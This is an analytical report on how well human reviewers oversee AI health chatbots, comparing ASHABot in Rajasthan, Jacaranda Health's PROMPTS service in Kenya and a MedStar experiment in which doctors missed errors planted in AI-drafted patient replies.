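Ramjee and colleagues illustrate this with an ASHA who asks at 9:30 am about the side effects of Antara. Five replies arrive over the next four hours. One is "Hi good morning", which GPT-4 ignores, and another only tells her not to worry. The other three mention irregular periods, lighter bleeding, weight gain, dizziness and stomach pain. At 1:40 pm the ASHA receives a paragraph that first states that Antara has no serious side effects and then lists the effects from those three replies.

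That statement seems to come from the ANM who wrote not to worry. It is also too reassuring, because long use of the injection can reduce bone density, which none of the five replies mentioned. A majority vote can filter out one ANM's mistake, but ANMs with the same training probably share many gaps in knowledge. The merged answer also looks more authoritative than any of the individual replies.

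### 264 questions and 19 answers

The trial ran for 107 days in 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, of which 1,612 were clinical questions. The chatbot answered 1,348 of these and replied "I don't know" to the other 264, which went to the ANMs.

| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered clinical questions | 264 | 16.4% of clinical questions |
| Prompts sent to ANMs | 6,915 | about 26 per question |
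| Prompts that ANMs accepted | 1,491 | 22% of prompts |
| Messages that ANMs sent back | 788 | 53 per 100 accepted prompts |
| Consensus answers | 19 | 7% of the 264 questions |

The ANMs ignored almost four out of five prompts. Even when they accepted one, they often sent nothing, perhaps because they saw the question only after accepting and found they could not answer it.

The software sent 26 prompts per question to only 15 ANMs, so some of them must have received more than one about the same question. The average ANM was interrupted by more than four prompts a day for three and a half months, even though the design was intended to save her time.

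The requirement for three replies then eliminated many of the questions that ANMs did answer. Questions drew an average of 2.28 replies, with a standard deviation of 1.76, so many almost certainly drew three or more, yet only 19 produced a consensus. The remaining replies were presumably greetings, statements that the ANM didn't know, or contradictory answers.

The replies were also slow. An individual ANM took 31 hours on average to reply, and the merged answer reached the ASHA after an average of 58.6 hours, compared with 2 hours 40 minutes for an expert's verdict in CataractBot. The standard deviation was 99 hours, so a few very late answers probably raised the average above the typical wait. Microsoft says the merged answer comes back "within hours", but that can only have been true of some of the 19.

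More than a third of the ANMs' messages came before their working day began at 9 am. Activity peaked at lunchtime, and no ANM replied after 5 pm, so an ASHA who asked a question in the evening had to wait at least until the next morning for an ANM's reply.

By the time a consensus answer arrived, the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere, and she often overlooked the new one. One ASHA who had asked about giving a baby too much iron syrup went to a community health officer, a nurse with a degree who supervises ANMs, who told her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked the chatbot three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent people to the two she already knew. A yoga practitioner who wanted to know how much exercise is right for pregnant women dropped the question.

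The "I don't know" responses were at least safe in that ASHAs knew to look elsewhere. For critical questions, they consulted their handbooks, the internet, a doctor or the ANMs who had been too busy to reply on WhatsApp.

### Why the ANMs did not reply

Ramjee and colleagues interviewed ten of the ANMs after two months. Most felt they had nothing to gain. Nobody paid them for their answers, and answering was one more online task on top of their other duties. The Kenyan service PROMPTS, by contrast, has a paid help desk for such work.

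Some ANMs found the questions too basic. One complained about "silly questions" on pregnancy and vaccination from ASHAs with years of experience. Such reactions make ASHAs prefer a chatbot. Some of the questions came from the software, since 59% of the ASHAs' messages were taps on its suggestions. Suggested questions also went to the ANMs if the knowledge base had no answer. Suggesting only questions that the chatbot can answer would spare the ANMs some of this work.

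ANMs also feared that others would judge them. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. The ASHAs could not see who had replied, and the field worker who trained the ANMs had explained this. But the messages stayed on record with the project, and most ANMs ignored a question rather than admit they didn't know. Their silence looked the same as that of an ANM who was busy. A "pass" button that nobody could hold against them might have helped.

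Part of the low response rate reflects good judgement. One ANM did not answer a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk and the ASHA had not specified this. Others received questions about doses without being told whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. They could not ask, because ASHABot had no way to pass a question back to the ASHA. Pressure to reply more often could therefore lead to worse answers. A minority of ANMs did feel safer because the software combined their reply with those of others.

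Unclear audio was another obstacle. Voice messages made up 38% of the questions that reached ANMs, compared with 27% of all the ASHAs' messages. Speech recognition transcribed BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC", and an ANM ignored the question because she thought it was about a vaccine she didn't know. In another case, it transcribed the Hindi word for weight as the word for a devotional song, and ANMs answered correctly only because they listened to the recording. But ANMs were often reluctant to play recordings in public. Ramjee and colleagues suggest letting ASHAs rephrase a garbled question before it goes to anyone else.

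The ANMs also got no feedback on their answers. The software thanked them after each reply, even if they had written "I don't know" or something incorrect. They wanted to learn whether they had been right, or at least to see what the other ANMs had written. Showing them the consensus answers would have taken almost no extra work, although there were only 19 in 107 days.

### What kept some ANMs involved

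A few ANMs took part eagerly. The most active sent 244 of the 788 messages and saw the questions as a challenge. When an ASHA asked about eye donation, this ANM consulted a doctor at the local hospital and passed on what she had learned. Another was pleased that the service reduced the time she spent on YouTube.

One ANM watched a YouTube video out of curiosity to learn the symptoms of an ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause life-threatening bleeding). She understood the answer but did not send it to the ASHA because she had no time to summarize the video.

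Two ANMs who were neighbours often worked on questions together, using each other's phones. When asked what folic acid is for, they searched Google, and one learned that it increases the number of red blood cells. That is true, but ASHAs mostly look after pregnant women, for whom its more important purpose is to prevent defects in the baby's brain and spine. Working together is a good way to learn, but if both neighbours reply, a single Google search can supply two of the three replies that a consensus requires.

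Some ANMs sent many answers because they wrongly believed the project was evaluating them. The researchers rightly corrected this belief in the interviews, but doing so may have removed one of the few incentives the ANMs had to answer.

These accounts come from the more willing ANMs. On Khushi Baby's recommendation, the researchers interviewed only those who had answered at least two questions, which left out five of the 15. Three ANMs never sent a message during the trial. They may have had different reasons, such as a phone with no storage left, a common problem among the participants. The interviews therefore cannot show which obstacle mattered most, or whether payment would bring in the ANMs who never replied.

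Ramjee and colleagues conclude that expert review "did not work as well as expected". They suggest looking into payment, showing experts how their contributions compare with their peers', and capping the number of questions an expert can answer in a day.

### Wrong answers never reached an ANM

The ANMs could not have caught the chatbot's wrong answers, even by answering all 264 questions within minutes, because they were asked only when it had no answer. Their *r* in the formula *e*(1 − *r* · *d*) was therefore zero. The research team and Khushi Baby staff monitored the conversations during the trial, but Ramjee and colleagues don't report how many errors this monitoring found.

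The best evidence on how often ASHABot was wrong comes from two doctors on the research team, who graded answers before the trial. The published accuracy scores are 93.7% from one doctor and 85% from the other. These are easy to misread, because 85% does not mean that 85 out of 100 answers were accurate. The averages and standard deviations fit a three-step scale on which the lowest mark still counted as 33% and the middle mark as 67%. Working backwards from them gives the following marks:

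| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 63 | 100 |
| Published accuracy score | 93.7% | 85.0% |
| Highest mark | 57 | 60 |
| Middle mark | 0 | 35 |
| Lowest mark | 6 | 5 |

The middle mark could mean that an answer was partly accurate or that the doctor could not judge it. The doctors may also have graded different answers. But each gave the lowest mark to between 5% and 10% of answers. By the same calculation, the first doctor found something missing in 20 of 63 answers and the second in 16 of 100.

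If 5% to 10% of the 1,348 answers in the trial were also inaccurate, the ASHAs received roughly 65 to 135 wrong answers that no ANM saw. The true number may have been lower, because Khushi Baby's field workers marked only nine of 299 actual answers as inaccurate when they reviewed the pilot, and the team fixed some of the causes before the trial. Even at that rate of 3%, the ASHAs would have received about 40 wrong answers, twice as many as the consensus answers the ANMs produced.

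The ASHAs were unlikely to notice a wrong answer. After one in five answers, they were asked whether the answer was helpful, and 95.7% of the replies were "Yes". But someone who asks because she doesn't know the answer can't easily tell whether a fluent reply is right.

### How far ASHAs came to rely on the bot

During a training session of about 15 minutes, the field worker warned the ASHAs that the chatbot could be wrong and advised them to ask their ANM if they were unsure. At first, many tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, or compared its replies with their handbooks. The replies passed these checks, so the ASHAs checked less and less. One ASHA asked the chatbot for dietary advice while visiting a woman with anaemia, and passed on the reply immediately. Another showed the chatbot's answer about Antara to two women who feared that the injection would make them infertile,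 and both came for the injection the next morning.

ASHAs told the researchers they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their ANM if the two disagreed. The chatbot's welcome message mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA believed that "whatever the government says is correct". The "I don't know" responses prevented some bad answers, but they also increased ASHAs' trust. Because the chatbot admitted when it had no answer, ASHAs assumed that the answers it did give were right.

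In the most worrying case from the interviews, an ASHA at a crowded vaccination session mixed up the vaccines for two babies, one two and a half months old and the other three and a half months old. She asked ASHABot, which replied that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and said that otherwise she would have gone back to the children's homes repeatedly to check on them. The reply may well have been correct, but as she recalled it, it dealt with the vaccination schedule and did not mention watching for side effects or telling a supervisor. An ASHA can more easily ask about a mistake when the chatbot never scolds her, but this also makes it easier for the mistake to go unreported.

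Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested whether the wording of an answer affects this kind of trust by showing 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan the same health content in four styles. The ASHAs liked stories from other ASHAs best, but often trusted these stories even when the advice was wrong. The health department's formal voice made the ASHAs more likely to pause, check and resist wrong advice, although they liked it least.

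This seems to conflict with the trust ASHABot gained from its government connection. Both findings can be true if official backing makes people trust a service in general, while stiff official language makes them read a particular answer more carefully. Wadhwa and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they tested how people responded to wrong advice, whereas people in the ASHABot interviews described their own trust.

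### Would the ANMs have caught the errors?

The obvious remedy would be to send ANMs the chatbot's answers too. This need not have overwhelmed them. The chatbot gave 1,348 answers, or fewer than 13 a day. If each had gone to just one of the 15 ANMs, each ANM would have had less than one a day to check on average, compared with the four prompts a day she received because the software sent every unanswered question to so many people.

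The ANMs might not have improved the answers. The chatbot advised an ASHA that people should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should take them at night after food, and her ANM agreed. Ramjee and colleagues judged the chatbot to be right. Iron is absorbed better on an empty stomach, although many people take it with food to avoid nausea. As a reviewer, this ANM would have replaced the chatbot's answer with her own. Another ASHA reported her ANM to a doctor for giving a deworming drug to a woman who was three months pregnant, when health workers generally give it in the sixth month.

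Doctors would probably be better reviewers, and they wouldn't have to read everything. A random tenth of the trial's answers would have been about 135, little more than one a day. Reviewing these would have shown how often the chatbot was wrong and on which subjects, though it would not have stopped a particular wrong answer from reaching an ASHA.

Any such review would also have to protect the ASHAs' privacy. Some already held back because they suspected that Khushi Baby was monitoring them. One deleted a question about menstruation because she thought a male field worker was writing the replies, and another did not ask about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her. Reviewers would need to see the questions without names, and they should preferably come from another district.

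### Thirty ANMs in four hours

Jain's *DILBot* describes a redesign in which the software sends an unanswered question to ten ANMs immediately, ten more after an hour and another ten after two hours. It stops after three relevant replies or four hours, whichever comes first. If the replies conflict, the majority decides; otherwise the model combines them.

The limit of four hours is a clear improvement on 58.6, provided that enough ANMs reply in time. In the trial they sent 11.4 messages for every 100 prompts. If all 30 ANMs have the same chance of sending a useful reply before the deadline, and each decides independently, the chance of getting at least three replies is as follows:

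| Chance that an ANM replies usefully in time | Chance of at least three replies from 30 ANMs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 11.4% | 68% |
| 6% | 27% |
| 3% | 6% |

The trial's 11.4% response rate includes greetings and replies that came days late, so the rate within four hours was probably well below that. Unless ANMs have become more willing to reply, most unanswered questions may still go without a consensus. But in this range, even a modest rise in the response rate would make a consensus much more likely.

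The redesign should reduce interruptions. Jain gives totals of more than 2,750 ASHAs, 500 ANMs and 26,000 questions. If the chatbot still had no answer to 16% of questions, and each of those went to 30 ANMs, the average ANM would have received about 250 prompts in total, compared with 461 during the trial. But Jain does not mention payment, feedback or a way to ask the ASHA for details, so the other complaints from the interviews probably remain.

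The service has grown since. Ho and Jain report that more than 11,000 ASHAs in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra have asked over 50,000 questions. Khushi Baby's *An integrated public health platform* reports 7,800 ASHAs asking 70,000 questions in 2025 alone. The two counts may cover different periods or define users differently. By either count, ASHAs have asked between four and nine questions each on average, while trial participants asked about 80 each in 107 days. A field worker phoned those participants regularly to encourage them, which is hard to do for thousands of people.

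Ho and Jain also say that the ANMs receive "every answer". That would be a major change, but it contradicts both the original design and Jain's slides, so it is probably a slip. Neither Microsoft nor Khushi Baby appears to have published ANM response rates since the trial, and it is still unknown whether the wider pool works.

ASHAs may also use the chatbot less than the numbers of registered users suggest. For *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ASHAs from 12 villages in southern Rajasthan. Nineteen had heard of ASHABot, which they knew as ASHA Saheli, but none had used it in the past month, and several seemed to confuse it with other apps. Asked when she had last used it, one described her workload, including the digital reports she now had to file. Another said that ASHAs could not afford the mobile data. The sample is small and comes from a single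 district, so use may be higher elsewhere.

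## PROMPTS in Kenya: a paid help desk behind an automated service

ASHABot's supervisors had other jobs and weren't paid to answer questions. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that works on care for mothers and babies, employs people to answer them. Its service PROMPTS (Promoting Mothers in Pregnancy and Postpartum through SMS) sends women free text messages with advice and appointment reminders, from pregnancy until the baby's first birthday. Women can text questions back from any basic phone, in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi mix of the two. Software answers most of the questions, and help desk staff answer the rest.

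The help desk began by accident. Jacaranda had planned only to send messages, but it set up a two-way line by mistake and found out when mothers started writing back (Alramamneh, *Technology in support of maternity*, 2025). At first, a single agent answered up to 100 questions a day, according to AWS (2025), the Amazon subsidiary that hosts the service.

| Period | Questions a day | Help-desk staff | Answered automatically | Response to urgent messages |
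|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the help desk | up to 100 | 1 | none | – |
| About 2021 | up to 3,000 | – | – | within an hour |
| Trial of 2021–22 | – | – | about 86% | within 1 minute |
| Early 2025 | 10,000–12,000 | 12 or 13 | about 70% | within 5 minutes |
| September 2026 | 15,000 | 18 | – | "immediately" |

The 2021 figures come from Jacaranda Health's website, and the trial figures come from *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The volume and automated share for early 2025 come from Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, published by the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds some of Jacaranda's work. The five-minute figure comes from Fast Forward's interview with Jacaranda's co-director, *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025). The latest row comes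 from NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026).

Almost all these numbers come from Jacaranda, and they may not count the same things. The fall from 86% to 70% does not necessarily mean that staff took over more of the work, because the higher figure may include mothers who got an automatic reply, found it unhelpful and then reached a person.

### How the software sorts a message

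The most detailed account of the sorting comes from Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (2023), which describes software that Jacaranda introduced in June 2022. This was a language model trained to put messages into categories, not to write text. It worked as follows:

1. The model estimated how likely a message was to belong to each of 58 categories, such as bleeding, headache or breastfeeding.
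2. Experts had given each category a risk score. The software multiplied each probability by the category's score and added up the results, and help-desk agents saw the messages with the highest totals first.
3. If the model was more than 75% sure of a category, the mother immediately received a fixed reply that clinicians had vetted. Each category had one reply for pregnant women and another for those who had given birth.
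4. The service then asked whether this had answered her question. If she replied "Yes", the software closed the case.
5. If she replied "No", wrote anything else or did not respond, the help desk had to follow up.

Adding up the risks lets a message the model is unsure about still rank high. Suppose bleeding has a risk score of 100 and diet a score of 5. A garbled message with a 30% chance of being about bleeding and a 70% chance of being about diet scores 33.5, far above an ordinary question about food. But if the model wrongly gives diet a 99% chance, the message scores about 6 and goes to the back of the queue.

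Fixed replies prevent invented facts, but the service can still send one that answers the wrong question. Rajasekharan told Fast Forward that when a pregnant woman in Kenya writes "my baby is not playing", she means she no longer feels the baby move, which can be an emergency. A model without local training often treats it as a question about a newborn's development.

In 2022 even serious symptoms could trigger an automatic reply. Zhang and colleagues' test of these replies included jaundice in newborns, which they call highly critical. *Faith's Story*, an undated post on Jacaranda Health's blog, describes agents handling urgent cases by day and automatic replies covering the night. In the post, a woman who reported bleeding received a warning within minutes, and an ambulance service later took her to hospital.

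Urgent messages now go to a nurse at any hour. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, told NPR that about 7% of messages enter a separate queue, where a nurse can look at the mother's earlier questions and call her. He said such a message "bypasses all AI functionality", though software still has to recognize it as urgent. Hamilton describes a woman whose baby stopped moving when she was nine months pregnant. PROMPTS told her to go to hospital, a nurse phoned to make sure she had been treated, and she later had a healthy baby.

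Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in Indian district hospitals, runs a service that receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) reports that the team first tried a simpler approach, giving a language model a list of danger signs and asking it to judge urgency. This caused trouble, and the paper concludes that the model was both interpreting the message and making the clinical decision. The team now uses the model only to pick out symptoms and applies fixed rules to decide what is an emergency.

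Jacaranda's 2022 software also separated these jobs, since experts set the risk scores. But it scored each category separately, while Noora's clinicians consider combinations of symptoms and the patient's circumstances. For example, a headache in pregnancy is usually harmless, but with blurred vision it can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure.

What counts as urgent also depends on who draws up the list. The help desk at MomConnect, the South African government's messaging service for mothers, also has to sort messages by urgency. Zhang and colleagues point out that a 2018 study of automatic sorting in South Africa gave top priority to messages about violence against women and mistreatment. The most frequent alerts named by Jacaranda's staff are all for medical symptoms: bleeding, reduced fetal movement, and fever and jaundice in infants.

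### What the language model sends, and who approves it

Jacaranda added a newer language model in 2024. It started with Llama 3, which Meta lets others download and adapt, and trained it in Swahili and on more than a million health questions and answers. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, presented at a conference in 2025, reports that the live version, UlizaMama, serves over 12,000 questions a day. PROMPTS received about that many questions a day in total, so the figure probably includes questions that the model passed on to staff.

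It is unclear how much of each reply the model writes itself. Rajasekharan spoke of "validated responses", which suggests that clinicians have still vetted the texts, but a model trained on a million answers can also write its own. Such a model can make up a dose, and a nurse would have to read that particular reply to catch the error.

The software sends routine answers to mothers without a nurse's approval. A person gets involved if the software flags a message as urgent or cannot confidently identify its topic, or if the mother is dissatisfied with the reply. Staff also audit answers afterwards, and Jacaranda has built an automatic auditor that continuously assesses the model's replies. Jacaranda's public accounts do not include the number of answers staff audit or the number of faults they find, which would be the most useful figures for judging the service.

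Rajasekharan said that a person verified the AI's guidance at first, and that Jacaranda automated more of the replies once it was confident that the model performed at least as well as a human. He did not explain how Jacaranda had compared the two.

The test that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 can't support this claim. They measured how often the software chose the same category as the help-desk agents. This counted the agents' choices as correct, so the software could at best have tied with them. Finding out whether it was better would have required independent clinicians to judge both sets of choices without knowing which were the software's.

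### How many danger signs the software misses

In that test, the software put 77.5% of messages into the right category, compared with 59.8% for the system it replaced. Many of the mistakes were probably harmless, such as confusing two routine topics. Zhang and colleagues report that precision for bleeding, the share of messages labelled "bleeding" that were about bleeding, rose from 59.6% to 78.3%. Precision does not show what share of the messages about bleeding the software missed, which matters more for safety.

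They also ran a two-week experiment with 5,323 real messages, assigning each at random to the old or the new software. Mothers replied "Yes" more often to the new software's automatic answers, by 40% for jaundice. According to the paper's abstract, the experiment showed that the new software was about 17% more accurate at predicting high-risk conditions. But a "Yes", like ASHABot's helpfulness ratings, shows only that the user was satisfied. One help-desk worker told Alramamneh about a woman, seven months pregnant, who had been bleeding heavily for three days and said "I thought it was normal!" She might well have replied "Yes" to a reassuring answer.

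More recent figures are hard to reconcile. Patel told Hamilton that the model classified questions by type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy, but at about the same time Alramamneh reported Jacaranda's estimate that the program made errors in 30% of cases. The 30% may be a misunderstanding, because the software also passed 30% of questions to staff. Or it may refer to errors in the replies rather than in the sorting.

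Even 93% accuracy would be weak evidence that the software can recognize urgent messages. If 7% of messages are urgent, software that never flagged anything would be right about urgency 93% of the time and would miss every emergency. The more important measure is the share of urgent messages that the software flags. If mothers sent 1,000 urgent messages a day and the software flagged 95% of them, it would treat the other 50 as routine.

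Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher at Virginia Tech, asked NPR whether anyone would catch such a message, and how quickly. Under the 2022 design, the help desk would find out if the mother replied "No" or didn't reply. Bringing in a person when a mother doesn't reply, instead of closing the case, is a sensible safeguard. An audit could also find the mistake, though perhaps too late to help that mother.

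There is also no accepted test for such services. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system that judges the urgency of messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The paper found no validated instrument for judging urgency from a patient's own written words without an examination or follow-up questions. Better figures may come from a project by Endless Health and The Agency Fund to document how well health AI tools perform. Jacaranda is one of the ten organizations in the project.

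### Whether the staff keep up

A paid help desk seems to answer urgent questions far faster than people who fit the work around another job. Jacaranda's staff reportedly reach urgent cases within one to five minutes, while CataractBot's experts took hours and ASHABot's supervisors took days. The comparison is somewhat biased toward PROMPTS, because its figures cover only urgent messages and come from Jacaranda itself.

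Besides paying its reviewers, PROMPTS has two advantages that ASHABot lacked: someone is on shift at all times, and nurses can phone a mother to ask what she means. None of the three services compared paid with unpaid reviewers, so it is impossible to tell how much each feature contributes.

Paid staff can still fall behind. Williams (2026) reports in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* that in 2024 Jacaranda noticed a small group of mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. They were resending the same questions because replies were slow, and the delays came from questions the model had passed to the help desk. Jacaranda trained the model on more topics so it could answer more questions itself, and response times fell.

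This fixed the delay by sending fewer questions to people. It may have been the right choice, but faster replies don't show that the automatic answers were as good as the nurses' answers. The "Health Score" Jacaranda uses to monitor the service doesn't measure whether the advice is correct. It consists of five measures: the time it takes to enrol, the share of women who consent, the share of texts delivered, the share of help-desk messages resolved, and the time it takes to pass data between systems.

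The speed measure did uncover a serious fault in Ghana, where response times rose from under two seconds to 45 seconds within a month. About 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers had no recorded pregnancy status, and the software kept trying to process their records. A missing status can also affect which reply a woman receives, because the software in the 2022 design needed her current pregnancy status to choose the right one.

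A rough calculation suggests that the Kenyan nurses have little time for each message. If each of the 18 works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 are on duty on an average day, spread over day and night. With 15,000 questions a day, 7% of them urgent, each nurse would get about 80 urgent messages per shift and have six minutes for each, including any phone call. If staff still handle 30% of all questions, as in early 2025, each nurse would get about 350 messages per shift and have less than a minute and a half for each.

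Spending one minute checking each answer before it went out would take about 44 nurses, not counting phone calls. That is more than twice the current team, but not unreasonable for a service with 700,000 users a year. It would also bring back the wait that automatic replies avoid.

### What the help desk costs

Hamilton puts the cost of PROMPTS at 74 cents per mother in early 2025. Williams reports an estimate of about $2.50 over a mother's whole time with the service. The published accounts do not explain the difference, which could come from higher costs or a different way of counting.

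These figures allow an estimate of the cost per question. At 12,000 questions a day and 650,000 registered mothers, the number Alramamneh gives for 2024, each mother asks about seven questions a year. With 15,000 questions and 700,000 users, it is about eight. The whole service, including the reminders and advice it sends out, therefore costs between 11 and 32 cents per question. Even if all the money went to the help desk and staff handled only 30% of questions, each question they handled would cost about a dollar at most.

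The sorting software is cheap by comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that it cost $632 a month, down from $819 for the system it replaced. A Jacaranda official estimated that the automatic replies built on it had cut the help desk's workload by about 12%. Further savings from automation would probably come mostly from employing fewer people, which gives Jacaranda an incentive to trust the model a little too readily.

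### Whether women with danger signs get care sooner

PROMPTS has stronger evidence of benefit than CataractBot or ASHABot, because Vatsa and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial with 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities. Women at half of the facilities were invited to join. Among other improvements, they later knew more about health, prepared better for birth and took better care of their newborns than women at the other facilities, but the effects were small (0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations).

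The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, which is what the urgent queue is for. (Alramamneh reports that PROMPTS made women more vigilant about worrying symptoms, but this was the only one of six areas without a clear improvement.) The confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, so there may have been a benefit about as large as those in the other areas. About 15% of the invited women did not report joining, and women at the other facilities could sign up on their own, both of which would have made any effect look smaller.

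The trial compared the whole service with usual care, so it can't separate the effect of the help desk from that of the reminders and advice. It also ended in August 2022, before Jacaranda introduced its newer language model. Women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths or serious illness.

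## The MedStar experiment: doctors who review drafts that contain errors

Researchers couldn't count the errors that reviewers missed in the Indian and Kenyan services because nobody knew which answers were wrong. An experiment can solve this problem by giving reviewers drafts whose errors the researchers know. Biro and colleagues, from the hospital group MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the US Naval Research Laboratory, published such an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The figures here come from two summaries of it, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

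The experiment imitated a common arrangement in American hospitals. A patient writes to the doctor through a website called a patient portal, software drafts a reply, and the doctor reviews and edits the draft before sending it.

### Eighteen messages and four faulty drafts

Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each worked through 18 simulated messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a serious fault:

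| Fault in the draft | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| A misspelt drug name | The patient looks up or asks for the wrong medicine |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | The patient gets a dose at the wrong time or not at all |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a blood clot | The clot travels to the lungs, which can be fatal |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Acids keep building up in the child's blood for lack of insulin, which can kill without hospital treatment |

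Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of them. One doctor caught all four. The other 19 each "sent" at least one reply with an error.

Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis. Given the average, about seven must have caught each of the other faults. The doctors were not much better at spotting a wrong word than a missing emergency, and with so few doctors, the difference could easily be chance. The doctor who caught everything may also have been lucky. If all 20 had a one-in-three chance of noticing each fault, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four.

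Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 doctors missed the fault in each draft, between four and eight edited the draft but left the fault in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these doctors had reviewed the drafts carefully.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. These opinions are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious fault. But at least 14 of the 15 doctors who considered the drafts safe had just sent a faulty reply. Doctors can't report errors they didn't notice, so a hospital that evaluates its drafting software by asking them will overrate it.

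### Why did they miss so much?

Biro and colleagues suggest several causes, including automation bias and declining vigilance. The doctors may have stopped looking hard for faults because most drafts were fine, or because they were tired from overwork. The researchers also mention confirmation bias, in which doctors assume that the draft matches their own view, and functional fixedness, in which a plausible diagnosis such as a stomach bug keeps them from thinking of others.

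These explanations are all plausible, but the experiment can't test any of them because every doctor did the same task under the same conditions. Testing for automation bias would require a second group who answered the messages without drafts, since some of those doctors might also have missed the ketoacidosis, or given outdated vaccine advice because they hadn't kept up with the changes. Testing for declining vigilance would require varying the share of faulty drafts, or shuffling the order and checking whether doctors missed more errors towards the end. Testing for fatigue would mean comparing rested doctors with tired ones.

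The right fix depends on why doctors miss the errors. Telling them to read more carefully may help if they are inattentive, but it won't help a doctor who doesn't know the current vaccine schedule.

### How far the result applies

Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts, and they caught the fault in about a third of the 80 reviews. If the reviews were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 44%. The real uncertainty is larger, because a doctor who is careful with one draft is likely to be careful with the others. Four faults also can't represent everything that goes wrong in AI drafts, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot.

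The simulated setting could have biased the result in either direction. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because they did not know the patients and no one would be harmed if they missed something. But they may also have been more careful, because they knew that researchers would examine their replies and they had no other patients waiting.

Doctors in real hospitals also ignore many drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes live pilots in which clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the drafts, though use rose to 36% in a later phase of one pilot. When a doctor ignores a bad draft and writes a good reply, the draft's error doesn't reach the patient, even if the doctor never noticed it.

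In the MedStar experiment, 22% of drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than in ordinary use. A doctor who encounters a serious fault in every fifth draft has more reason to look for one than a doctor who encounters one in a hundred, so doctors may well catch less than a third of the faults in ordinary work. Patients would still be safer, because there would be fewer faults to miss. If 1% of drafts were faulty and doctors caught a fifth of the faults, eight bad replies per 1,000 would reach patients, compared with almost 150 at the experiment's rates.

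### Edited replies that stay close to the draft

An earlier study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), examined how a draft changes what doctors write. In 2023, the researchers used GPT-4 to write 100 simulated questions from cancer patients, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words, and later edited replies that GPT-4 had drafted. Each doctor handled 26 messages.

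The doctors also rated what would happen if a draft went out unedited. In 11 of their 156 ratings (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. The hospital's parent organization, Mass General Brigham, presented these figures as shares of GPT-4's replies, but they are shares of the doctors' ratings. Two doctors rated 56 of the drafts, so the 11 ratings could refer to as few as six drafts. Most of the dangerous drafts failed to convey how urgent the problem was but contained no false medical statements.

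The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to GPT-4's originals than to the doctors' own replies. GPT-4 gave more background and self-care advice than the doctors did but was less likely to tell the patient to come in. Chen and colleagues worry that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient, when they were supposed to use the draft to express their own.

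The doctors also agreed with each other more when they had drafts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Consistency benefits patients if the advice is good, but if GPT-4 underestimates a symptom, six doctors who edit its draft may all underestimate it too.

Trust in machines can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors did not know who had written the drafts and thought a human had written GPT-4's in 31% of cases. They may have been anchoring, which means staying close to a given starting point. Staying close to a draft isn't always a mistake, since a 34-word reply leaves a lot out. Chen and colleagues' article doesn't report how many of the dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing, so it is evidence that drafts influence doctors, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

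GPT-4's error rate is out of date. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing who or what had written the replies. Drafts from Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals, scored 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from systems a hospital built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, scored 4.27 and 4.39. Cao and colleagues caution that they did not establish clinical safety.

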